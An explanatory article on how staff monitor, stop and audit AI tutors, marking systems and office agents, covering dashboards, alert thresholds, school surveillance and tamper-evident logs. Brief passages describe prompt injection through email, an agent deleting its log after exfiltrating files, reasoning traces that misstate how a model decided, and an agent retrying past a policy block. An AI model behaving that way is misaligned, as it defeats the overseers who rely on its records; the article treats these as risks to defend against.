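# Monitoring and stopping AI tools in use: what staff can see, what they can halt, and how buyers require it

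## What supervising an AI tool involves

Schools, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) for a good deal of ordinary work, such as explaining fractions, marking essays and answering mail. The staff who look after these tools did not build them and mostly cannot inspect how they work inside, but they can watch what a tool produces, judge it and step in. Legal and policy writing calls this human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Some oversight happens before a tool goes into use, but the EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can then still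 act before an output takes effect.

Supervising an AI tool involves three parties. The supplier provides the tool. The deploying organisation is the school, hospital or office that uses it under its own authority. The supervisor is the staff member responsible for watching the tool in use. The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the EU AI Act, calls the supplier the "provider" and the deploying organisation the "deployer". The supplier's product may run on another company's AI model. *Generative AI*, the product safety standards that England's Department for Education updated in January 2026, requires the supplier that deals directly with a school to make sure that companies further up the supply chain meet their share of the standards.

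### Three cases

One example is an AI tutor, a chat program that all 30 pupils in a class use at once during a mathematics lesson. An education-technology company supplies it, the school deploys it, and the class teacher supervises it. The school's safeguarding lead, who is in charge of child protection, receives any alarm about a pupil's welfare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of such a tutor in five UK secondary schools. The trial randomly assigned 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 to either pre-written hints or live chat with a tutor on Eedi's mathematics platform. In some chat sessions, a human tutor worked alone. In the others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and one of 17 expert human tutors read each draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw anything.

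Supervising a marking system is different because it works through exam scripts in batches with no pupil present. A testing company supplies it, an exam board or education department deploys it, and a senior examiner supervises it. In 2025, a temporary technical fault in one such system in Massachusetts gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests, across 145 districts, according to the Boston.com news report *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). (The state education department said one or two students were affected per affected district, which seems inconsistent with its own totals, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each.) A summary of the same report describes how the fault was found. The state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to query the scores. In mid-July a teacher in Lowell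 noticed scores that looked wrong, and on a second reading one essay went from zero to six points out of seven. Cognia, the testing contractor, rescored the affected essays, and the episode was over by early August.

The last case is an office agent that reads and sends mail for the staff of a school, clinic or council department. A software company supplies it, the organisation deploys it, and an administrator supervises it. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot would only describe. Because anyone can write to its mailbox, the office agent is exposed to "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. An international expert report on AI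 safety research and the management of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists defences against prompt injection among the research priorities.

How these tools fail depends a good deal on how long one waits.

| | Within a minute | Within a day | Within a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | A pupil reads a wrong or harmful answer, or mentions abuse at home and gets a hint about fractions | The same faulty explanation reaches the whole class, or an alert about one pupil sits unread | Pupils let the tool do their thinking, or come to depend on it emotionally |
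| Marking system | A fault spoils hundreds of marks, which nobody outside has seen yet | The exam board releases the batch | Pupils appeal, resit or lose course places because of wrong marks |
| Office agent | A confidential file goes to the wrong parent | The agent sends one mistaken reply to everyone who wrote in, or obeys a planted instruction | Staff stop reading what it sends, and errors build up in the records |

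Most of these cases are illustrations, but the English *Generative AI* standards directly address the harms that the tutor could cause over a term. Under these standards, products should report to teachers how often pupils hand their thinking over to the tool, how personally and emotionally each pupil engages with it, and for how long. A teacher could read every message in a lesson and find each one acceptable while a pupil gradually stopped working anything out alone. The cases also differ in how long a mistake can still be fixed. A wrong mark can sit in a database for a week without harming anyone, but the confidential file can't be recovered once the agent has sent it.

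### Three positions for the human

A supervisor can approve each output before it takes effect, watch the tool work and intervene when something looks wrong, or make only high-level decisions, such as whether anyone uses the tool at all. In its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the European Commission calls these human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes human-in-command as humans determining the high-level functioning of the AI, which would include what the tool is for as well as whether it runs. For a school that has bought a finished product, though, human-in-command can amount to one on/off setting in an administrator's console.

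The practical difference between forms of supervision is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor must approve each output, none are released, but if they only watch, all of them are. A supervisor who controls only access to the tool doesn't see individual outputs.

In the LearnLM trial, tutors approved each message the model drafted before it was sent, and the results give some idea of what this check catches. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. When they later reviewed the messages they had changed, they found no harmful content and five factual errors. This is encouraging about the model, but Google and Eedi were assessing their own product, and because the tutors searched for errors among the messages they had changed, the count would not include a mistake that a tutor had let through. The LearnLM Team also found that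 pupils did at least as well with the supervised model as with a human tutor alone on every learning outcome it measured. This result applies only to the model with a tutor supervising it, because the trial had no group of pupils who used the model unsupervised.

An ordinary class has one teacher and no spare tutors. If each of the 30 pupils received one message a minute, a teacher who approved every message would have two seconds for each and no time left to teach. So in normal use the teacher watches the AI tutor instead, looking in on some conversations and relying on alerts (automatic messages that a particular exchange needs attention) for the rest. This means some problems that approval would catch are missed. In the trial, 44.3% of edits were made because of pacing, the most common reason, as LearnLM often went on asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. Another 19.5%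 adjusted the persona or tone of a message. An alert that responds only to harmful content would not have flagged any of these problems.

Ofqual (2026), which regulates exams in England, said in January that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its rules, because a marking decision requires human judgement. It thinks AI is more promising for checking markers' work and training them. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, relies on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, and also applies the rule where a school or college does the marking itself. A marking system in England therefore belongs in the approving position if it produces marks.

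How closely the person has to look is harder to settle. Exam boards already supervise their human markers partly by sampling. According to Ofqual's May newsletter (2026), examiners train on a common mark scheme and senior examiners review samples of scripts. Sampling is a good way to find a marker who is too harsh throughout, but a poor way to find a rare fault. In Massachusetts, roughly one essay in 536 had a wrong score. If those essays were scattered at random, a checker who drew 100 essays would have had about a 17% chance of finding at least one of them, and a checker who drew 1,000 about an 85% chance. A board that releases AI marks after checking a sample is monitoring the system rather than reviewing each mark, whatever its procedures call it. Having a person sign off every mark doesn't guarantee real review either. The EDPS points out that when an operator accepts an output mainly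 because the system produced it, the decision has in effect become automated.

No single level of oversight suits the office agent, because some of its actions can do much more damage than others. Sorting incoming mail needs little more than an occasional look, but sending a pupil's medical details to an outside address needs closer oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar approach in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks for its user. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences and actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and Operator declined some high-risk tasks altogether. More generally, the EDPS (2026) recommends, in a checklist published in May, fitting oversight to the context and the level of risk. For the office agent, this could sensibly mean that staff approve mail leaving the organisation and monitor the agent's other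 actions. However, Bengio and colleagues write that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions.

### Four meanings of "transparency"

Suppliers and regulators often promise that an AI tool will be transparent, and the word covers at least four different things.

It can mean disclosure, or telling people that AI is in use. UK data protection law, for example, requires organisations to inform people of certain automated decisions about them. It can also mean documentation, a written account of the system. The English *Generative AI* standards call for extensive documentation, including the intended age group and subject, evidence for the supplier's claims, and the policies behind its safety decisions.

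Explaining an output is a separate task. A pupil who gets two marks out of seven wants to know why, and Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, thinks students in important exams should be able to ask. A current AI model's explanation may be unreliable even when it reads well. Bengio and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the reasoning that produced its answer.

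Live visibility, usually called real-time monitoring, means that a supervisor can see the tool's inputs, outputs or actions soon enough to change what happens next. This is the subject here, and other kinds of transparency do not provide it. Even if an exam-marking system is clearly labelled, comes with extensive documentation and gives reasons for every mark, the senior examiner might still not know that this afternoon's batch has gone wrong.

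Rules about transparency often don't require live visibility either. The monitoring part of the English *Generative AI* standards does ask for it, saying that a product should alert "local supervisors" when a pupil seeks out harmful content or says something that suggests a safeguarding problem. But the Department for Education wrote that part for products that pupils use, so it clearly covers the AI tutor. The department includes marking and office administration in its list of educational uses, but not among the uses it names for monitoring.

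### Seeing and stopping

The ability to see what an AI tool is doing is separate from the ability to stop it, and an organisation can have either without the other. Perez distinguishes the technical means of interrupting a system from the authority to use them, and a supervisor needs both to stop a tool.

People may be able to see how an automated system is used without being able to stop it, as happened with England's 2020 exam results. Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18, based on each school's past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. This is only loosely comparable to live supervision, because the members were advisers and had not been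 asked to monitor a running system. Similarly, a teacher may be able to read every pupil's chat with an AI tutor but have to ask the IT department to switch it off.

The reverse happened in American schools in August 2026, when Google opened its Gemini chatbot to pupils of all ages through its learning platform, Google Classroom, in districts that had already given pupils some access to Gemini. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, reports that Google says district administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. Finding out what pupils do with it is harder. Tammy Wincup, who runs the online-safety company Securly, said that Gemini's presence on several platforms leaves administrators playing "whack-a-mole" to work out where pupils can use it and how they do. Arman Jaffer, whose company Brisk Teaching sells AI tools that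 run alongside Google's, described a gap between how teachers think pupils use Gemini and how pupils actually use it.

Both executives sell products to schools in this market, so their complaints deserve somewhat less weight. But an apparent inconsistency in the same article gives them some support. The principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio said that Gemini is off there because the teachers as a whole have not been trained in it, yet the photographs show pupils at Plymouth using the Gemini app on 28 August, with a teacher supervising. Perhaps the school had turned off the Classroom tab and left the app on, or staff made an exception for one lesson.

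## Seeing what a tool is doing while it is in use

Real-time monitoring products differ in how soon a supervisor can see an event, which pupils, apps and hours they cover, and how much detail they show. A supervisor may see the full text of an exchange, a short summary, or only a warning symbol beside a pupil's name.

The delay before staff see what a tool has done, plus the time they need to respond, must be shorter than the time the harm takes to become permanent. If an exam board holds its results for a week before releasing them, a nightly report on the marking system counts as real-time monitoring, because the board can still correct every mark. A screen that shows the office agent's emails one second after they are sent doesn't count, at least when an email contains a confidential file, because staff can't undo the disclosure. For the AI tutor, the acceptable delay varies. A teacher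 can correct a muddled explanation of fractions at the end of the lesson, but a pupil who types that she has swallowed tablets needs someone within minutes.

### Forms of monitoring

A live view of a conversation gives the most detail and lets the supervisor step in at once, by correcting the AI tutor's explanation, taking over the chat or walking over to the pupil. The human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* had a live view and could also hold a message back. Watching a whole class this way is slow. A teacher who spends 20 seconds on each of 30 conversations needs ten minutes to get round them all, so a bad answer could stay on a pupil's screen for most of that time. Some schools get a live view from general classroom software rather than the AI tool. According to IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?*, such software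 lets a teacher see every pupil's screen, close tabs and lock websites. This would work for any chatbot that runs in a browser.

A live class summary shows the teacher the whole class at once but omits most of the wording of individual conversations. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a research system of this kind for programming lessons. Each student has a card on the instructor's dashboard that updates as they work, and a language model sorts students' questions to show who is mostly reasoning and who is mostly asking for answers. The instructor can open one student's exchanges with the AI and can change how the AI behaves towards that student or, with a single button, towards everyone. The equivalent for the marking system would be a running chart of the marks awarded so far. The chart would reveal whether the system had become too harsh throughout, but a fault in one essay in 536, as in Massachusetts,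 would hardly change the average.

With automatic alerts, the supervisor does nothing until a message arrives. Some teachers interviewed for *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up classroom chatbots, liked this approach. One said the flag would be "our go-to", in place of checking every chat. Others wanted summaries and the option to open a pupil's history after a flag. An alert lets a supervisor intervene with one pupil or stop one action, but between alerts the supervisor learns nothing about what the system has missed.

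An end-of-day report comes too late to affect the conversations it describes, but a teacher can use it to change the next day's lesson or the tutor's settings. The teacher also has more time to read carefully, though there is a limit to how much one person can read. Mike Kentz, an educator who grades pupils' chats with AI, keeps them to around ten messages to make the grading manageable, according to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*. Even at that length, a class of 30 produces about 300 messages.

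Giving staff every transcript has drawbacks. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) draws on design sessions with four instructors and two students. The problems that came up included workload and the effect on students, who may ask fewer candid questions if they know a teacher can read their chats. Instructors who read the chats may also struggle to tell productive use from overreliance. The resulting design shows a summary of each chat session by default and keeps the raw chat out of view.

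### Experiments with teacher dashboards

The best experimental evidence predates the current generation of AI tutors. In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University tested Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose pupils were using mathematics software. The glasses displayed icons for pupils who were idle, guessing rapidly, overusing hints or still making errors after hints. The experiment involved 286 middle-school pupils in 18 classes with eight teachers. It compared lessons with the full glasses, lessons with a basic version that lacked the advanced analysis, and ordinary lessons. Pupils learned most when teachers had the full version.

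Teachers seem to have used the information to decide which pupils to go to. Tes reports that they spent more time with pupils who had started out weaker, which narrowed the gap in learning. In The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*, one teacher says he could sometimes correct a pupil's algebra from across the room. Giving Compass reports that he could stop the class for a group lesson if the display suggested that few pupils had mastered a skill.

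Even with the basic version, however, pupils were less likely to "game" the software. Holstein and his colleagues thought some of the benefit of monitoring might come from pupils knowing that a teacher was watching, rather than from anything the teacher did with the data.

I wouldn't carry the Lumilo result straight over to a chatbot.

The older software had the correct answer to each step, so it could count errors reliably. A language-model tutor produces free text, so a dashboard has to use another model to judge what that text shows about the pupil. If that judgment is wrong, the teacher may go to the wrong pupil.

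Newer studies make a good case that teachers need a live dashboard, but they offer weaker evidence that one works. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) observed live school lessons in English as a foreign language in which pupils could ask a language model for help with writing. The teacher had previously learned what the class was struggling with from repeated questions, but heard fewer of them once pupils took their questions to the AI. Outgoing pupils kept asking the teacher while quieter ones relied more on the AI, so the teacher's view of the class was skewed towards those who spoke up. The paper recommends a live dashboard showing common errors and progress. *LearnLens* (2025) presents one that summarises pupils' written answers during a lesson. Teachers appreciated its clear visualisations, but their approval doesn't show that pupils learned more. The LearnLM trial did use random assignment,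 but it compared supervised AI with other kinds of help, so it can't show what a dashboard adds.

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), university students objected to a system that would call a teacher over whenever it judged that they were struggling. Some expected to be embarrassed in front of classmates, and one pointed out that the AI might misread the behaviour of students with ADHD. Several preferred to get a hint themselves first. Teachers in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of school classrooms, thought that pupils' fear of monitoring would depend on how much they already trusted the teacher. For ordinary learning difficulties, it seems sensible to offer the pupil help first and show the teacher discreetly. Signs of suicide risk or abuse are different, because waiting for the pupil to ask for help could be dangerous.

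### How an alert is made

A pupil may tell an AI tutor something worrying. Before a safeguarding lead can act, the system has to capture the text, score it, compare the score with a threshold and send the result to someone, who has to read it.

Monitoring starts with capturing what pupils do, and later steps cannot make up for anything missed. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* uses data from Bark, a school monitoring company whose software had fairly typical coverage. Bark's tools captured text, images and video, in English and Spanish, from school Google accounts and school devices. They collected nothing from personal devices, so Bark could not monitor a pupil who moved from a school laptop to a phone. If pupils speak to the tutor, software must turn the speech into text before a text classifier can use it, and a transcription error can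 remove a crucial word.

A classifier is a program that scores how likely each message is to belong to a category such as self-harm. It can get a message's meaning wrong. According to IndyStar, a 14-year-old in Florida typed "I have a gun" into Google Translate and was charged with a felony, although he had no gun. Similar errors occur with images. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that software in Lawrence, Kansas, wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's work. Unfamiliar slang and languages that the classifier handles badly can lead to misses as well as false alarms.

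A message's meaning can also depend on the messages around it. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, describes a pupil who searched the internet for the main nerve in the forearm and for a nerve near the wrist, then asked an AI tool how to commit suicide. Each search alone could be biology homework. The last question was explicit, and the online-safety company Securly identified the pupil to district officials. A system that scored messages one at a time would probably have let the searches through, and one that covered only the chatbot would not have received them.

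The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Companies often work with schools to set it. Where the alert goes next depends on the product. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that ten advertised automated flagging by AI, but only six described a human team that reviews the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, but an overnight alert is of little use if it goes to a safeguarding lead who is asleep. Only two companies offered crisis response by their own staff.

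Alerts can also reach people who should not see them. Several parents told the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, that schools had shared information from alerts with other pupils, sometimes with a whole class. CDT (2023) links this to a lack of training. Only 31% of teachers at schools with monitoring said they had received guidance on using it privately and securely.

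The last step is a person reading the alert, often without the surrounding conversation. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her complexion replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The school's software flagged it, and by the end of the morning she was under arrest. Her mother said the context showed that it wasn't a threat. Here the software did find a violent sentence, and the worst harm came from how adults responded. (Staff may also accept a flag simply because a machine raised it, a tendency known as automation bias.)

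Some alerts for the office agent require no judgement about what an email means, such as a rule that flags every attachment going to an outside address. If staff send such attachments all day, however, the administrator still has many alerts to read.

### What false alarms cost

The number of messages flagged for review depends heavily on how rare real problems are. Suppose 10,000 pupils in a school district each send an AI tutor 20 messages a day, for a total of 200,000. If one message in 10,000 is a real concern, there are 20 a day, and a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 18.

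If the classifier also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 199,980 messages, it produces about 1,000 false alerts. Staff then receive 1,018 alerts, of which 18, or 1.8%, are real. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 51 hours a day, which is roughly full-time work for seven people. On average, each pupil in the district would set off a false alert every ten school days.

Changing the threshold changes both error rates. The middle row below is the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible error rates. The high threshold catches 60% of real concerns and wrongly flags 0.05% of other messages, while the low one catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%.

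| Threshold | Real concerns caught | Real concerns missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 8 | 100 | 11% | 6 hours |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 51 hours |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 201 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one saves 45 hours of reading a day but misses six more real concerns. Moving from the middle to the low one finds one more but adds 150 hours of reading a day. No school would assign enough staff to read every alert at the low threshold (the bottom row). If a school used that setting anyway, people would presumably skim the alerts or stop opening them, and the number of concerns caught on paper would be a poor guide to how many they noticed.

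A better classifier would help, but it would have to be much better. For half of the alerts to be real while the system still caught 18 concerns, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 11,000. A more practical step is to group messages, so that a pupil who writes five worrying things in one chat generates one alert. Another is to have trained reviewers read the flags before they reach the school, although that mostly moves the work to the supplier.

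The example treats messages as independent of each other, but real messages aren't. A distressed pupil may write several, giving the classifier more than one chance to flag the problem. False alerts also cluster, for instance when a whole year group is writing about *Macbeth*.

In practice, Securly classed about 2% of nearly 1.2 million pupil interactions with AI as potentially unsafe, close to the rate in the bottom row. The figure for internet searches was 0.4%. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, said it was too early to explain the difference, but noted that the company has had years to refine its system for searches and has only just begun with AI. Pupils may also tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine. The volume of flags was far lower than in the example, at about 18 per district over 12 weeks (roughly 24,000 flags from more than 1,300 districts).

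The Lawrence school district had a much better ratio of real to false alerts. The monitoring company Gaggle sent it more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework, which leaves at least a third that staff thought worth attention, compared with under 2% in the example. One likely reason is that Gaggle uses human reviewers, who may have removed many false flags before they reached the district. The Lawrence figures cover only the alerts the district received, so they don't show how many real concerns the software missed.

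### Safeguarding and privacy

Monitoring is routine in American schools. *Hand in Hand*, a CDT survey (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that 89% of teachers and 87% of pupils said their school tracked pupils' online activity, but only 50% of parents said the same. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continued outside school hours and 29% said it extended to pupils' personal devices.

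Schools have serious reasons to monitor pupils. One pupil in Securly's data asked an AI tool to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Without monitoring, no adult at the school would have known. Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle's software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's founder, Jeff Patterson, told IndyStar that the median time between a pupil typing a suicide note and a call to the school is about seven minutes. Even a false alarm can do some good. A counsellor quoted in *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* said that alerts gave her a chance to meet pupils she might not otherwise have met.

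The evidence behind these claims is thin. The seven-minute figure comes from the company, and Lurye notes that suppliers don't disclose their rates of false alerts. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the software works. A fair test would estimate how many of the same pupils a friend, parent or teacher would have noticed anyway, which a count of alerts can't show. An executive at Lightspeed, another supplier, told IndyStar that outcomes are hard to prove because the success stories are so sensitive. That is reasonable, but schools still have to rely largely on suppliers' word when they buy the software.

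Even the outcome of an alert can be hard to interpret. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health assessment. The alerts may have helped protect 72 children in real danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. The total doesn't show how many of the children were helped, harmed or both.

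When The Seattle Times and The Associated Press investigated school surveillance, their reporters accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 sensitive pupil documents through a records request. Newsday reports that the documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. Schools also use monitoring for purposes other than safety. In *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), CDT's survey from the year before, 37% of teachers said their school or district used monitoring to detect cheating with generative AI.

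Another objection is that monitoring may stop pupils from writing what they think, often called a chilling effect. CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) found that about half of pupils, and more than six in ten of those with a learning difference or physical disability, were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. CDT campaigns on the subject, and a survey of pupils' own accounts can't measure how much they actually held back. Still, the finding fits the Lumilo study, in which pupils also seemed to behave differently because a teacher was watching. In that study the change was welcome, because pupils stopped gaming the software.

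This matters for safeguarding as well as for privacy, because an alert system depends on pupils writing things down. In the worked example, if pupils kept half of the real concerns off the school's system, the classifier would catch nine a day instead of 18, while the false alerts would stay at about 1,000.

The case for monitoring is strongest for tools that the school gives to pupils. A child who tells the school's AI tutor about abuse at home might reasonably expect somebody at the school to respond, and England's standards for AI products call for alerts in such cases. The case is much weaker for a private message sent on a personal device at night, where the intrusion is greater and staff are least able to respond. Telling pupils what the system reads and who receives the alerts wouldn't remove the chilling effect of monitoring, but it would at least let them choose where to ask for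 help.

### What current products show staff

Colleague AI, a classroom product with an AI tutor, gives teachers the full chat logs. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), an account of its development with secondary teachers, also describes a short summary of each pupil's conversation and a class-wide list of common questions and points of confusion. Teachers can use these to reteach a topic or plan a follow-up activity, so these features are more useful for reviewing conversations afterwards than for flagging a problem as it happens, even if a teacher can open them sooner.

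Securly's product is aimed more at administrators. Since November 2025, districts have been able to set limits on how pupils use AI, and the tool deflects requests that break them. A pupil who asks for a finished assignment may get general information on the topic, and one who asks about a medicine's dose is told to speak to a trusted adult. This happens within the conversation, before staff see it. About 95% of the deflected requests were attempts to get the AI to do schoolwork. For some safety concerns, Securly "unmasks" the pupil and informs district officials, but Klein's article gives no figure for how long that takes.

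Gaggle's ReachOut AI is a chatbot for emotional support. Gaggle promises pupils an anonymous space and says that its trained crisis counsellors step in when a conversation suggests a safety concern. The first person to see the problem would then be an employee of the supplier, and the announcement doesn't state how quickly counsellors respond or when they tell the school. It includes an invented conversation in which a pupil writes that they could disappear and it would take days for anyone to notice. The chatbot replies with sympathy and a question. Whether that message would bring in a counsellor is exactly what a school would need to know about the threshold, and Gaggle doesn't explain it. (The chatbot also calls the pupil Heather, which is odd for an anonymous service.)

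A school that buys one of these products will still see only part of what its pupils do with AI. In Securly's data, ChatGPT accounted for 42% of interactions, Securly's own chatbot for 28% and Google's Gemini for 21%. MagicSchool, SchoolAI, Brisk and other education tools made up the remaining 9%. The data covers only districts that use Securly, so national shares may differ. Still, teachers with an excellent dashboard for one classroom tutor could easily miss most of their pupils' AI use.

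## Logs and later review

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI tool received, produced and did. When a parent complains about an email or a school queries a mark, staff can use the log to find out what happened. Live monitoring depends on someone looking at the right moment, whereas staff can search a log later for things nobody thought to check at the time, provided the system recorded them.

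Schools often have other records that look similar to logs. A chat history shows the conversation as the user sees it. It usually leaves out the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, the documents the tool looked up and anything a filter blocked. In many products, the user can also delete it. A usage statistic, such as the number of messages a class sent this week, can't be used to recover individual messages. An explanation gives reasons for an output, and the model often writes it afterwards, when someone asks.

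An audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out. Researchers differ on whether to store the model's written reasoning as well. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that leaves it out because the reasoning varies between models and versions, storing it raises privacy problems, and model companies' contracts may forbid customers to keep it. If a log includes reasoning, reviewers should treat it as another output, not as a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

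### What a useful record contains

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen, and who was on duty? |
| User or pseudonym | Whose request was it, and who else might the fault affect? |
| Model and configuration version | Did the tool change shortly before the fault? |
| Input | What did the tool actually receive? |
| Output | What did the pupil, examiner or recipient see? |
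| Retrieved sources | Which file, web page or email did the tool draw on? |
| Actions taken | What did the tool send or change, and what needs undoing? |
| Filter decisions | Did a rule allow, hold or block the output? |
| Alerts | Whom did the system warn, and when? |
| Human overrides | What did a supervisor reject, edit or reverse? |
| Stops and restarts | Who stopped the tool, who restarted it, and when? |

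*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the office agent. An agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the log records both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded version. A reviewer who sees only the log can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a second attempt to get round the rules.

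A missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a school requires a person to approve every attachment sent to an outside address. If the log has no field for approvals, a reviewer can't tell from it whether anyone broke the rule. A log may also show that the agent queried the pupil database but omit the search terms and the result, so the reviewer can't tell what the agent looked for or found.

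*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer include the permissions under which an agent acted. Inputs and outputs are easy to capture as they pass through the software, whereas someone has to design a way to link each action to its permission.

Investigating a problem with an AI tool can depend on knowing which version was in use. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose AI tool drafts notes of patients' visits. Months after launch, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often where the clinician had used the tool. To find out whether the tool contributed, the office needs to know which version and prompt template were active at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. In many organisations,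 these details are scattered across supplier documents, configuration settings and email threads.

The sample record below comes from an invented incident. A parent asks the school office for a copy of her son's support plan, and the office agent attaches the plan of another boy with the same surname. The record lists what the agent proposed separately from what it carried out, as Agent Flight Recorder does.

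| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:07:32 (UTC+1) |
| Acting for | School office, staff member S-017 |
| Versions | Model 4.2; office instructions 12; mail tool 3.4 |
| Input | Message M-9921 from parent P-204, asking for her son's support plan |
| Retrieved sources | Parent contact list; pupil file F-3307 |
| Proposed action (output) | Send reply R-5518 to P-204 with F-3307 attached |
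| Filter decision | Rule 7, attachment to outside address: hold for approval |
| Alert | To administrator A-03 at 14:07:33 |
| Human decision | A-03 approved without changes at 14:07:41 |
| Action taken | Sent R-5518 at 14:07:42 to one recipient with one attachment |
| Stop or restart | None |
| Fingerprint of previous record | 9c41…e2 |
| Fingerprint of this record | e07b…5d |

From this, the school can establish within minutes that the agent opened the wrong file and that the attachment rule worked. It can also see that the administrator approved the email eight seconds after the alert, and that only one person received the plan. The record doesn't show why the agent chose F-3307. Perhaps it searched by surname alone, which the supplier could test. The entries refer to the email and the plan by number, so someone investigating the incident need not read a child's medical details to follow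 it. (Many systems would split this record into several entries, one for each event. That works as long as the entries share an identifier.)

### Whether staff can trust the log

An agent that can change files may be able to change its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. An attacker who planted an instruction in an email could make an office agent send out confidential files and then delete the record of it. It is safer to have separate software write the log and to give the agent no permission to edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

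People can alter logs too, including a supplier's staff after an embarrassing failure. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a text with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The chain works like this:

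1. The logging software writes the first record and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It copies that fingerprint into the second record, then calculates the second record's fingerprint from its whole contents, including the copy.
3. It repeats this for every new record, so that each fingerprint depends on all the records before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the beginning. The first mismatch shows where someone changed, removed or inserted a record.

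If somebody later changes the recipient in record 48,213, that record's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 48,214. Correcting the copy changes the fingerprint of record 48,214, so the copy in the next record must be corrected too, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder with full control of the log could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets the operator store the latest fingerprint in an external location that nobody can edit. A school could get much of the benefit by having its logging software email the fingerprint to its auditor every night. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, for about $2.30 per 100,000 events, so that two organisations that don't trust each other can both check the record. They accept that hash chains with write-once storage are enough for an internal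 audit, which covers most of what a school would need.

Hash chaining can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain contains no trace of an omitted event and a false record can be chained in the same way as a true one.

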